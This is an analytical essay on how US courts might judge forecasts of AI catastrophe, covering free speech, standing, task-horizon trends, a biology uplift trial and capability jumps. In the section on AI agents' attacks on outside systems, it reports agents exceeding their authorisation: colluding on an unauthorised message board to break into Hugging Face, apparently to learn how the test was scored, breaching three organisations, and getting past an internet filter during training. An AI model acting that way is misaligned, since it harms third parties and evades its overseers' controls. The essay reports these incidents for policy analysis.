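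The forecast had support, since China had spent years collecting data on Americans by other means and its laws let it compel TikTok's owner to cooperate. The Court also treated the law as content-neutral, because Congress could have passed it to protect users' data regardless of which videos they watched. But the decision is a weak basis for AI law, because the Justices ruled a week after hearing arguments and stressed that their holding was narrow. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral.

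Speech restrictions don't always have to be content-neutral when national security is involved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prohibit Americans from training listed terrorist groups, even to resolve disputes peacefully. The law restricted speech because of its content, but the Court accepted the prediction that such help could free a group's resources for violence. A legislature worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism would cite *Holder* to defend a restriction, and a developer challenging it would cite *Brown*.

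### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

Developers have a reasonable argument that the First Amendment protects AI models. People write the code, choose how a model should answer, and use the model to produce essays and pictures. Users also have a right to receive information. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

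That reasoning applies less well to a trained model, which consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an instruction. No person chooses each sentence the model produces, and some of its possible actions, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, don't express an opinion. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

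How strictly courts check a forecast will probably depend on what the law restricts. A rule that developers must protect a model from theft has little to do with speech. The same is true of a ban on releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, at least if it targets what the models do rather than what they say. A ban on models that explain how to grow a virus would be harder to defend because it depends on the content of the explanation, though that may be the harm the legislature fears.

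Laws that make companies publish information also raise free-speech questions, because they compel speech. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier models, and New York's similar RAISE Act can both be challenged on this ground. The Supreme Court has said that even under the more lenient test for factual disclosures, the harm must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical" (*NIFLA v. Becerra*, 2018). A state could probably meet that standard with laboratory evidence that a model helps people find dangerous software flaws, even if nobody had yet used it in an attack.

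No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a forecast AI catastrophe can justify restricting speech. In March 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to block a California law requiring summaries of training data. The judge found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge found the company's case too speculative. It relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed.

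Rulings on more familiar harms have differed. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on technology that creates fake nude images, citing the state's interest in protecting the public from them (Kim, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, 2026). The same month another judge ruled against Montana's law on AI deepfakes in elections (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). These cases give little guidance on forecasts, since fake images of both kinds already exist.

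### Suing over a harm that has not happened

A company can usually challenge a restriction as soon as it applies. Someone who fears that the government has done too little will find it harder to sue, because federal courts hear cases only from people with an actual or imminent injury of their own, a requirement called standing.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that expanded surveillance of foreigners abroad. They believed the government would intercept their calls with clients and sources. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, because the injury had to be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a long chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. The challengers had spent money to avoid being overheard, but the Court said people can't create standing by paying to avoid a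 speculative harm. A few months later, leaked documents showed that the government was using the law on a large scale.

*Clapper* allowed that a "substantial risk" of harm could sometimes be enough for standing, and the Court confirmed that alternative in 2014. "Imminent" is still stricter for standing than in the hazardous waste law, where the injury may come years later.

A plaintiff worried about an AI-assisted epidemic would have trouble meeting either standard. A stranger would have to obtain the model, get useful help from it, make a pathogen and release it, and the disease would then have to reach that plaintiff. The plaintiff would also have to show that a court order could reduce the risk.

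Large groups can sometimes use statistics to show that some of their members are likely to be harmed. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. The rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by only about 1 in 200,000 or somewhat more, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would develop the disease. This reasoning works when each person's risk is largely independent of everyone else's. If an epidemic has a 1% chance of happening, adding members does not make it likely that any of them will be hurt, because there is still a 99% chance that no epidemic occurs.

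States can establish standing more easily. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court gave the state special consideration and noted that rising seas had already begun to take its coast. The ruling helps less in suits over AI catastrophes that have not begun. State courts can also set looser standing rules for their own cases.

Federal courts are therefore likely to hear more complaints that the government acted on a weak forecast than that it ignored a strong one. Congress could give people a right to petition an agency about a dangerous model and require an answer by a deadline, as it did for species. But a petitioner who disliked the answer would still have to show a personal injury before a federal court could review it, and the beetle's defenders could not show one for Oklahoma.

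## Putting forecast AI harms through the species-listing test

Suppose Congress passed an AI law that copied the test for listing a species. An agency could act against a harm from frontier models if serious damage was likely within the foreseeable future. Officials would have to identify the threat, work out how far ahead the data let them predict both the threat and the response to it, and decide whether serious harm was more likely than not. For seals, the response is what the animals do when the ice melts, but for AI it is what people do: developers add safeguards, software companies repair weaknesses and governments pass laws.

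The law would also need a severity threshold in place of extinction. This section uses California's figures, so "serious harm" here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or about $1 billion in damage.

AI help in making biological weapons is hard to assess with this test because the catastrophe has only been forecast. Attacks on outside computer systems by AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) are easier to assess because agents broke into several such systems in 2026. Both forecasts depend partly on how capable models will become. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the seal biologists' decades of ice measurements is the task horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

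### Measuring the threat

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% task horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

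If t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 50% chance with an eight-hour task and a 20% chance with a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. An employer who needs dependable work should use the 80% horizon, but an attacker who can easily try again may need only the 50% horizon.

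An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any job a person does in a day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times also know little about the project behind each task, so the horizon is closer to what a new employee could do than to what an experienced one could.

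In January, METR (2026) published three growth rates, each starting from a different year, which lead to very different projections. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in METR's January table, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The last two columns project that horizon forward at each rate.

| Models since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
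| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, a model could do tasks of less than two working weeks at the slowest rate and about nine months at the fastest. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. Enlarging the set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

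The set also had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how much harder a task it could do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers almost 16 months of progress. Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

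METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

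The gap is wider in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do inside AI companies. From the companies' own data, he calculates an 80% task horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

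Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He is right that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR agrees. But the upward trend doesn't depend on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of that gain may not be real, because staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, but at least part of it very likely is.

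An official could therefore find that models are becoming more capable, much as everyone in the seal case agreed that the ice would melt. The size of the threat is much less certain and might vary a lot between kinds of work.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Officials ended the polar bear forecast at about 2050 because the climate models' projections began to diverge after that. By the same method, a year or so seems a reasonable limit for predicting how capable AI models will be, because forecasts based on METR's slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of two after about five months and by a factor of four after about eleven. An official could make a vaguer prediction further ahead, such as that models in 2030 will be better at finding software flaws than today's models.

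Forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports having seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps a task horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

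Another forecast failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that by 2028 models could have a time horizon of more than seven minutes on problems they must solve without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers roughly estimated that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes.

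Larger panels have also tended to be cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

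If experts consistently guess too low, officials could reasonably adjust the estimates upwards. Because this would correct a known error, a court should treat it differently from giving endangered whales the benefit of the doubt. But the evidence for a consistent error is still limited to a few forecasts over a short period, and some of those drew attention because they failed. They were also forecasts of test scores, and someone who predicts test scores well may not predict epidemics well.

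The newest evidence has shortened many forecast timelines, though outsiders can check little of it. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

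The cause of the acceleration affects how long it will last. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress may accelerate further. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. In that case, the acceleration could fade when the money runs short.

Outside researchers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying its release would help competitors. A regulator that relied on the report would have trouble defending its decision. The Fisheries Service published its ice projections and their weaknesses, and anyone could dispute them during the comment period. An AI agency would need legal authority to obtain the redacted evidence and a way to let independent experts examine it.

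### Help in making biological weapons

A model could contribute to an epidemic by explaining to an untrained person how to make a pathogen. Models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. But a person can follow good instructions and still fail in the lab, and METR's task horizons, which mostly concern software, provide little evidence of whether an untrained person would succeed.

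The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 participants ordinary internet access and 77 the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

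On the trial's main outcome, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to measure AI's effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or raising it to about two and a half times that rate.

Other results favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped a little, and fairly good evidence that it did not help enormously.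 Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

None of this shows what later models can do. The trial tested models from mid-2025. One of their main weaknesses was that they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make these mistakes less often. The trial also did not test trained biologists, groups working together, or people with more than eight weeks. A single trial can't establish a trend, but if researchers repeated it every year with new models, officials would have data to project from.

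The response is even harder to predict, because an epidemic depends on whether developers' safeguards work, whether suppliers notice a suspicious order, and how quickly health authorities contain an outbreak. The safeguards that several developers added in 2025 may reduce the danger, but they are also a sign that the developers take it seriously.

Officials would then have to decide whether a serious epidemic was likely. Suppose that without AI there is a 1% chance that someone will deliberately cause one in the next ten years. If AI made successful attempts 1.4 times as frequent, the chance would rise to about 1.4%, and at 2.62 times, the top of the trial's range, it would rise to 2.6%. To make an epidemic more likely than not, AI would have to make successful attempts almost 70 times as frequent. But if the chance without AI were 25%, making successful attempts 2.62 times as frequent would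 raise it to 53%.

Nobody knows the right starting figure. The trial's ratio may also be a poor guide, because it describes typical laboratory tasks, whereas an attack takes many steps. If AI made each of five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be more than five times as likely to succeed. AI might also encourage more people to attempt one.

The danger from AI-assisted biological weapons therefore fails the species test on the public evidence. Officials can describe how the harm would happen, and there is some evidence that models help a little, but nothing shows that a serious epidemic is more likely than not within any period they could justify. The newt's fungus failed the test for the same reason. Officials would have a much better argument under a law like the 1970 Clean Air Act, which requires a lower probability when the harm is graver.

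### Attacks by AI agents on outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

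At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That breach was much smaller, but it happened after OpenAI had had strong reason to be careful for two months.

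For this harm, officials would be in nearly the same position as with the polar bear, whose numbers were already falling in Western Hudson Bay. They could point to real intrusions involving models from two companies and explain how they happened. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured rapid improvement in agents' hacking ability, so it would be reasonable to predict that agents will be capable of more serious intrusions a year from now.

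The response has been fast but inconsistent. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident as the basis for a test of whether a model will go beyond its assignment when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a company's test of its own product for a known fault is weak evidence of how the product will behave elsewhere. OpenAI soon shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

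The government's response is also hard to predict. The agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats, who take control of Congress next year, want binding rules. But as of 4 December there was no consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence).

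Whether the harm is likely depends on how severe it must be to count. If agents break into outside systems at random about once a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one intrusion within a year. At four a year, the chance is 98%. The true rate is unknown, partly because the public learns only about cases that someone detects and discloses. But even the lower rate passes a "more likely than not" test, unless developers stop running such agents or contain them much better.

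None of these intrusions, however, is known to have caused anything near $1 billion of damage. If there are four a year and one in a hundred causes serious harm, the chance of serious harm in the next year is only about 4%. If the number doubled every year, there would be 124 over five years, and the chance of serious harm in that period would reach 71%. An official who wanted to act could make that calculation, but both the doubling and the one-in-a-hundred figure are guesses, and a five-year window is much longer than the capability data support.

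Further intrusions by AI agents therefore pass the test, but serious harm from them does not yet. A law triggered by unauthorised access to an outside system would cover this danger now, while one triggered by deaths or $1 billion of damage probably would not. This gives legislators a good reason to set a low severity threshold for light duties, such as reporting an incident or keeping agents in secure test systems, because these impose little burden if the larger disaster never comes.

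### Where the comparison with species breaks down

The climate projections in the seal case rest on physics. Scientists know why carbon dioxide warms the air and why warm water melts ice, so they have reason to expect the process to continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its past results well, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why task horizons should double every few months.

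Trends without a physical law behind them can still be reliable. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express uses Moore's Law as its main example. This is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace, and it held for more than 50 years. The comparison gives some support to short extrapolations, but Moore's Law is famous because it lasted, and people have forgotten many trends that did not. METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth would level off. Officials might not notice the trend ending until after it had begun to slow.

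The polar bear ruling suggests that an AI agency could use task horizons only to support other evidence, such as incident reports and companies' records of how their agents perform at work. Officials used their two weak models of the bear population in the same way. If the agency's case depended on the task-horizon curve alone, it would deserve to lose.

There is also no base rate for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, whereas an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires. Seal biologists had no base rate either, since no population of bearded seals had ever lost its spring ice. They relied on what they knew about how seals use ice. An AI agency could likewise break a catastrophe into steps and collect evidence on each, as the biology trial did for laboratory work. That is the right approach, but the overall estimate is only as reliable as the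 least reliable estimate in it. For biological weapons, that is the estimate of how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

Without a base rate, even well-informed people can disagree about whether something is "likely". In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates of when AI will be able to take over AI research completely. Mowshowitz disagreed with the group in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of this happening in 2027 slightly below 50%. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described that view as an outlier even among people who worry about such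 risks. A reasonable chance may justify a great deal of precaution, but it doesn't mean more than 50%, and an official applying the species test would have to acknowledge that.

Unlike seals, developers can also react to a forecast and change the outcome it predicts. A company warned that its model may help terrorists can add safeguards, and if no attack follows, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong or the safeguards prevented one. A forecast can also increase the risk if companies that expect a rival to make rapid progress cut back on testing to keep up.

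A partial solution is to predict what would happen under the rules already in force, as the Fisheries Service did with emissions. An AI agency could give full credit to binding safeguards and less to promises that a company can withdraw. Otherwise, a developer could defeat any forecast by promising to behave better. This approach will overestimate some harms because companies often keep their promises. The agency should therefore revise its forecast whenever there is good evidence that a safeguard works.

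The hardest difference to address is that a listing identifies a species at risk, while an AI rule would restrict a product that might cause harm. A company ordered to withdraw a model could reasonably ask whether that model is dangerous and whether withdrawing it would help if a rival sells an equally capable one. A regulator couldn't answer either question with a forecast about frontier models in general.

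The AI law could separate the finding of danger from the choice of duties, as the species law does. A finding that agents will probably break into more outside systems could justify requiring every frontier developer to report intrusions. Before ordering one company to withdraw its model, the agency would need evidence about that model, such as a test in which the model attacked targets it was not authorised to attack.

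## What sudden capability jumps do to a test built on trends

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, released a collection of short computer games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. At least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it on first sight. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper about the games, reports that the best AI model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

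An official who extended the trend in those scores in the spring would not have predicted the September result. That is a problem for the species test, which relies on extending trends for as long as the data support them. But people use the word "jump" for several different events. Progress may speed up. A model may gain an ability that earlier models lacked almost completely. An ability may improve steadily until someone can do damage with it. Or the ability may have changed little, and the scoring or the test set-up made the change look large.

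### When a trend gets steeper

A trend that speeds up is the least troublesome of these for a regulator. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. From 2023, the record score on this index rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The record among reasoning models has since risen by 14 points a year. Their trend line also started about 5 points above the older one, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old pace.

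Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of the four measures it examined showed the same pattern, a single jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change.

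If the trend steepens, officials can fit a new line, as long as they notice soon enough. All four models that set records on Epoch's index between February and June 2026 scored within two points of the trend line, so officials would have had nothing to correct. But Epoch fitted the line to those same models, which makes their closeness to it weaker evidence of predictability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' 80% task horizons for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government made public in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizons would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

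Two models then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Like METR's longest tasks, these had become too easy to show how far ahead a model was. AISI had also limited how much text each model could process, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate a task horizon.

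GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 158.7 on Epoch's general index, slightly below the 160.1 expected from the trend. It was far above AISI's trend on hacking tasks and scored 0.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An official who followed only the general index would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was an ordinary model. An average over many skills changes smoothly partly because a jump in one skill barely moves it, and so it may miss a jump in a dangerous skill.

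AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview from the same development process, and that version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Regulators could miss a change like that if the law had them examine each model only once, on the day of its release.

### When the measurement creates the jump

Researchers have argued about sudden gains in AI since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On multi-step reasoning, for example, models below a certain size did no better than chance, and models above it did much better.

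Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sharp jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores jump suddenly, while finer measures of the same models, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct word, improve smoothly.

Suppose each question on a test has a ten-word answer, a model gets a point only if every word is right, and its chance of getting each word right is independent of the others. At 50% accuracy per word, it answers about one question in a thousand correctly. At 70% it answers about 3%, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Steady gains in accuracy per word therefore produce scores that stay nearly flat and then rise sharply.

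The reply did not end the dispute. Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text during their initial training, instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they found a threshold at which some abilities appeared, even with smoother scoring. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still leaves open whether an ability counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one.

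For a regulator, which score better reflects the danger depends on the harm. If an attack works only when every step works, the pass-or-fail score is closer to the danger than the smooth one, because someone who gets nine of ten laboratory steps right still hasn't made a virus. Schaeffer and his co-authors may well be right that many of the jumps were predictable in principle, but only for people who were already tracking the smooth score and knew what level of it mattered.

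The ARC-AGI-3 scores have a similar feature. The score for each level of a game is the square of the model's efficiency compared with a person's. If a person needs ten moves, a model that needs 40 scores about 6%, one that needs 30 scores about 11%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs ten scores 100%. Each improvement saves ten moves, but the first raises the score by about five points and the last by 75.

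The software around the model, which testers call a harness, can matter even more. It passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls how much the model can remember. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one researchers built for such games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the special harness.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the older moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. Astra's score rose from 62.7%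 to 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features.

News reports compared that 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the figures came from different tests, and admitted that TNW had printed the comparison itself. On the standard harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, between OpenAI models released about two months apart.

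A higher score that comes from changing the test set-up is a poor measure of progress, but officials shouldn't dismiss it as harmless. If two settings can triple a model's score at a game, they might also make a released model much better at something dangerous, and people outside the developer may be the ones who find them. A test with a weak harness can therefore lead to a false forecast of safety, as well as the false appearance of a jump in capability.

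### When the break is real

Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest example of a sudden break from a trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) compared the power of explosives with that of the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, so no one could have predicted the jump from the record of earlier explosives.

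Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games is a good candidate for a real break in AI progress, and ARC Prize called it a "step-function change". The squared scoring explains less of this than it might seem to, because squaring makes little difference when a model either plays nearly as well as people or doesn't finish at all. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to learn to finish the games first and to become efficient much later. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

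But these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* had already warned that developers could raise their scores by training models on many imitations of the games, and outsiders can't easily rule that out. Even a real jump in performance on unfamiliar games might have little bearing on the harms a regulator fears.

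### When steady progress reaches a dangerous level

For about eighty years, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose slowly as passenger liners improved. Then in 1919 two pilots flew across nonstop, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. The record jumped even though aircraft had been getting faster gradually since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could fly at 30 miles an hour, about as fast as a liner. Aircraft couldn't compete for the record until they could carry enough fuel to cross the ocean.

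Grace thinks careful observers could have predicted the similar leap that came in 1957, when the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile. The time it took to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all, so anyone who watched rockets improve could have worked out that delivery times would fall sharply as soon as rockets had the range.

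Hacking by AI may follow this pattern. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 72% at 99%. Someone who recorded only completed attacks would have little warning before the success rate jumped. AISI also counts how many steps each model completes, so it can track progress toward a full attack. GPT-5.5 finished this attack in three of ten attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the attacker started inside it, so attacking a real company probably requires a more capable model.

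Officials can still apply the species test to this kind of jump if they know the dangerous level in advance. They knew it for the American burying beetle, whose limit of 95°F let them estimate when each region would become uninhabitable. No one has found an equivalent figure for AI. An evaluation might show that a model completes 60% of the steps in making a pathogen, but officials still wouldn't know whether an amateur becomes dangerous at 60% or at 95%.

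### How often technologies jump

Since AI has a short history, officials might look to other technologies for a base rate of sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a large attempt to find one. It examined 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the price of books, and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance arrived. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five and so arrived 95 years early.

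Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one advance that came ten or more years early. The researchers most trusted the jumps that came at least a century early and were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. These jumps appeared in 32% of the trends, and ten events accounted for all of them. On average, each trend had about 0.001 of them a year, or one every thousand years.

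That rate is probably too high for technology in general because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a separate list of 50 technologies, and its author judged that 12 had seen big discontinuities. The author assumed that, on closer study, a third of those would meet AI Impacts' strict standard, or about four in 50, and suspected that even this was too many.

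The AI cases in AI Impacts' own collection are reassuring at first sight. The best chess program's rating never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also showed no jump of that size in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won the main contest and set off much of the later investment in AI.

But AI Impacts' ten-year threshold does not suit a field that moves this fast. If a capability doubles every four months, a model two years ahead of the trend would be 64 times as capable as expected, which could easily turn a harmless system into a dangerous one. AI Impacts would not count that jump because it is less than ten years ahead of the trend. The historical rate is therefore a poor guide to the jumps that would matter most to an AI regulator.

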